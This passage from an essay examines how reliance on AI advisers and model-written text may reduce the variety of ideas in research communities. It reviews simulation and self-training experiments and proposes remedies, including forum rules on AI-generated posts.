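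A personalised AI adviser worked better. It tried all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommended the one that would help that researcher most. When researchers had a 25% chance of consulting it, a community with this adviser did best. At 75%, that community also settled too early, and a mixed community, where only half the researchers had the adviser, did best. The researchers with the adviser found quick improvements while the others kept exploring.

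In a second version, consulting the AI took the place of a researcher's own experiments rather than of copying from neighbours. The shared adviser always did worst in this version, partly because a researcher who rejected its advice had still used up a turn. Real researchers lose time in the same way when they spend an afternoon asking a model for ideas and discard them all.

The simulated researchers know immediately whether advice would help and never accept advice that would make them worse off. Alignment researchers can't check advice this way, so a bad suggestion could spread among them for years, and the simulation may understate the danger. On the other hand, the simulation's shared adviser can only pass on what somebody has already found, while a real model can propose something new. The result also depends on the problem. When each choice depended on ten others instead of five, consulting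 the personalised AI more often became helpful.

### Ten rounds of self-training

O'Brien and colleagues simulated the people in the loop. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) used real but very small language models to test whether several models that learn from one another's output decline more slowly than one model that learns only from its own.

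The researchers began with a fixed set of about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and divided it at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model. Each copy trained on its portion, then read short passages from that portion and wrote a continuation for every passage. The researchers pooled the continuations, shuffled them and divided them among the copies as the next round's training text. They repeated this for ten rounds, each time measuring how well the copies predicted genuine Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

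A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the original text. Its average performance since the start remained the highest for only two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. The group of 16 began badly, since each model was trained on only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved as the rounds went on. Hodel and West think the group improved because text that contains nothing new for the model that wrote it can still be informative for another.

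Variety helped more when the models were larger, with 350 million parameters instead of 125 million. A single model of the larger size declined more steeply, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real Wikipedia text in every round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

The experiment supports the idea that a group of different models resists decline better than one model does. It is weaker evidence about variety of opinion, because Hodel and West divided the text at random, so the copies differed in which articles they were trained on but not in outlook. The test also measured how well the copies predicted Wikipedia, not how many different ideas they could express. In practice, companies also keep adding new human text and discard much of the worst model output.

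The result is still relevant to the rationalist forums. In the experiment, no two copies started with the same text, whereas commercial developers mostly draw on the same web crawl, including any copy of LessWrong in it. A researcher who consults models from four companies may therefore get much less variety than from four of Hodel and West's models.

### Possible remedies

Using several models is the easiest remedy to try. But if researchers in a field use three models in proportions of 70%, 20% and 10%, the diversity score that Wright and colleagues used for claims gives the equivalent of only about 2.2 models, even assuming the three are completely different. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different companies proposed similar solutions to creative problems and strongly favored digital technology. Models from 33 developers also gave similar estimates of the risk from AI. A second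 model can catch the first one's random mistakes, but it will probably share many of its assumptions.

O'Brien's mixed community suggests another kind of variety, in which some researchers work without AI. A funder could reserve part of its budget for them, or for problems on which models perform badly. Those researchers would probably publish less in the short term, so a funder that judged everyone by how many papers they publish would pressure them to use models again.

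Researchers could also write down their own ideas before consulting a model. This should prevent what happened at the grant-writing day, where ChatGPT's list came first. Nobody seems to have tested this approach directly in research, and the simulation supports it only by analogy. Writing first also doesn't protect the final text. The British participants who wrote with models had already written their own paragraphs and still preferred the model's version most of the time.

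A funder could run a cheap trial by asking 100 teams for project ideas. Half would record their ideas before using a model, and the other half would start with the model. Reviewers who did not know which half a team was in could then count the different ideas each half produced and rate their quality. Variety across teams matters more than variety within each team, because every team might come away with more ideas than before but have the same ideas as the others. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied.

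Researchers could also prompt a model for rival framings, for example by asking how a labour historian, a military planner and a safety researcher would each rank the dangers of AI. In *IDEAFix*, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas as a whole stayed within the same range. Prompts also work only for alternatives the user thinks to request, and the model's version of a labour historian may be a caricature, two problems that asking an actual historian would avoid.

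The forums have tried to control the AI text their members publish. LessWrong's earlier policy barred first-time writers from including any AI text and told established members not to post model output with little or no editing. The 2026 rules require members to put such text in the marked blocks. One moderator partly dissented from the new policy in a LessWrong comment and worried about the effect on the site's culture. When people publish a sentence, they imply that they consider it worth saying, and nobody has made that judgement about text straight from a model.

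The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. This failed because some members made needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially (EA Forum, 2026). Since July 2026 the site has scanned every new post with a detector called Pangram and labelled it with the amount of AI writing detected. Comments and short posts known as "quick takes" get no label. The moderators call the detector "remarkably accurate" but give no error rate.

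*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* instead proposes requiring authors to improve AI-written text until it is worth reading and worth training on. This rule addresses the loop most directly, because it treats every post as possible training text. However, an author who can't tell a good idea from a fluent one won't be able to apply it.

Rules about text can slow the last step of the loop, especially if developers use the labels to leave model-written passages out of their training data, but they do much less to slow the earlier steps. A researcher who takes an idea from Claude and writes it up in their own words has followed the rules, and no detector will flag the text. A forum that keeps out AI text might even become more attractive to developers looking for human writing, which would give its members more influence over the next models.
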